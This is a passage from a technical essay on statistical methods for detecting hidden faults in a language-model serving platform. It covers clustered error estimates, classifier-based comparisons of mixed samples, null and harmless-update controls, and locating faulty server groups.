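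Ignoring this dependence also makes results look more precise than they are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that on a reading test with several questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one. The same problem arises when a model answers one question many times. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole groups of related answers.

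Giving both sides the same prompts cancels out differences in difficulty, but the fault may affect some prompts more than others. Suppose it raises the failure rate by 20 points on half of the prompts and not at all on the rest. At a signal fraction of 16%, 31,000 responses per side from 1,000 prompts would give about 4.9 standard deviations. The same number of responses from ten prompts would give about 2.7, because those ten might include too many or too few affected prompts. The testers should therefore use many prompts with a few dozen responses each.

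### Training and the held-out test

The classifier learns to predict which side each training response came from, and the testers then use it to score the responses in the test part. It is unlikely to separate the two sides well. A classifier that used only the automatic check would have an AUC of 0.55 for signal against background, so its AUC between the two sides would be 0.508 at a signal fraction of 16% and 0.5004 at 0.8%.

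To check whether such a small value could be due to chance, the testers shuffle the side labels among the responses to each prompt and recalculate the AUC without retraining the classifier. They have to keep responses from the same session together when shuffling.

### Two control comparisons

A low p-value would not show that a fault caused the difference. *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026) uses two controls that testers could adapt. A language model rates responses from 1 to 7, and one control compares the ratings of two samples from the same unmodified model. The average difference should be zero, and Kaplan measured −0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.18 to 0.08).

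In the other control, a quantized copy of the model proposes tokens, and the full model accepts or replaces them by a rule that leaves the distribution of responses unchanged, apart from rounding. The difference should again be zero, but the responses pass through much more complicated software. If the plain comparison shows a difference, the judge or the analysis is biased, but if only this one does, the software is at fault. This control revealed two defects during Kaplan's development work.

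For the service test, the testers would first run the whole procedure, including training, on two samples from the same platform on the same day. Any difference would point to a mistake in the analysis, such as a feature that reveals which sample a response came from. They should repeat this control many times, because one correct result isn't enough to estimate the false alarm rate. In Kaplan's study of medical advice, confidence intervals for two samples of the same model excluded zero in 2 of 40 cases, as expected at a 5% rate. At that rate, six or more would occur by chance only about 1.4% of the time.

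The other control compares responses from before and after a harmless update, such as a thoroughly checked move to different chips. If the classifier separates these samples about as well as it separates the suspect ones, it has probably learned the effects of ordinary updates. The testers can then remove or adjust the features responsible and start again with fresh data.

Kübler and colleagues measured the size of such effects by rerunning an unmodified Llama model and by running it with different software, on a single processor and on an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of scores flipped, but overall accuracy never changed by more than 0.14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.1. A fault that adds 1.6 points to the failure rate would stand out against differences of this size, but one that adds 0.08 points would not. So at a signal fraction of 0.8%, 12.5 million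 responses would be useful only if an equally large control showed that the two backgrounds differed by much less than 0.08 points.

The testers should decide beforehand how small the difference in the harmless-update control must be, because a result may be "not significant" only because the sample was small. For the 16% case, they could require the 90% confidence interval for the difference in failure rate to stay within 0.8 points of zero, which is half the expected effect. With 31,000 responses per side, the interval extends about 0.5 points on either side of the measured difference, so the control passes if that difference is within about 0.3 points of zero.

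As in the particle searches, the testers should also check that the procedure can find a planted signal. They could deliberately misconfigure a server and mix its responses into an ordinary sample.

### From high scores to the faulty servers

If the main comparison shows a difference and the controls do not, the testers read the highest-scoring responses. They would immediately notice Thai characters or broken code, but not a higher rate of ordinary mistakes. At a signal fraction of 16%, the fault would cause only about 7% of the failures, and nothing in the text of those failures would distinguish them from the rest.

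The company's logs record which server handled each request, information that an outside tester lacks. Engineers could check whether high-scoring responses came unusually often from one group of servers, then send the test prompts directly to that group and to the others. The signal fractions would be 100% and 0%, and about 900 responses per side would be enough to reach five standard deviations.

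For a routing fault, then, the company might do better to skip the mixed samples and compare groups of servers from the start. Testing 100 groups with 900 responses each would take 90,000 responses, far fewer than 12.5 million per side. CWoLa is more useful to customers, who cannot see the servers, and for faults that cannot be identified from the logs. The compiler error may have been one of these, since it depended partly on which operations had run before.

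As with a suspected fault in a new model version, the testers need to confirm their explanation on new responses. If the fault has disappeared by then, as the 16% peak did after an hour, they have to use the 20% of prompts they set aside instead. With about 15,600 responses per side from the worst hour, the expected difference in failure rate would be 3.5 standard deviations. That is strong evidence for a single comparison chosen in advance, though it falls short of the physicists' standard for a discovery.
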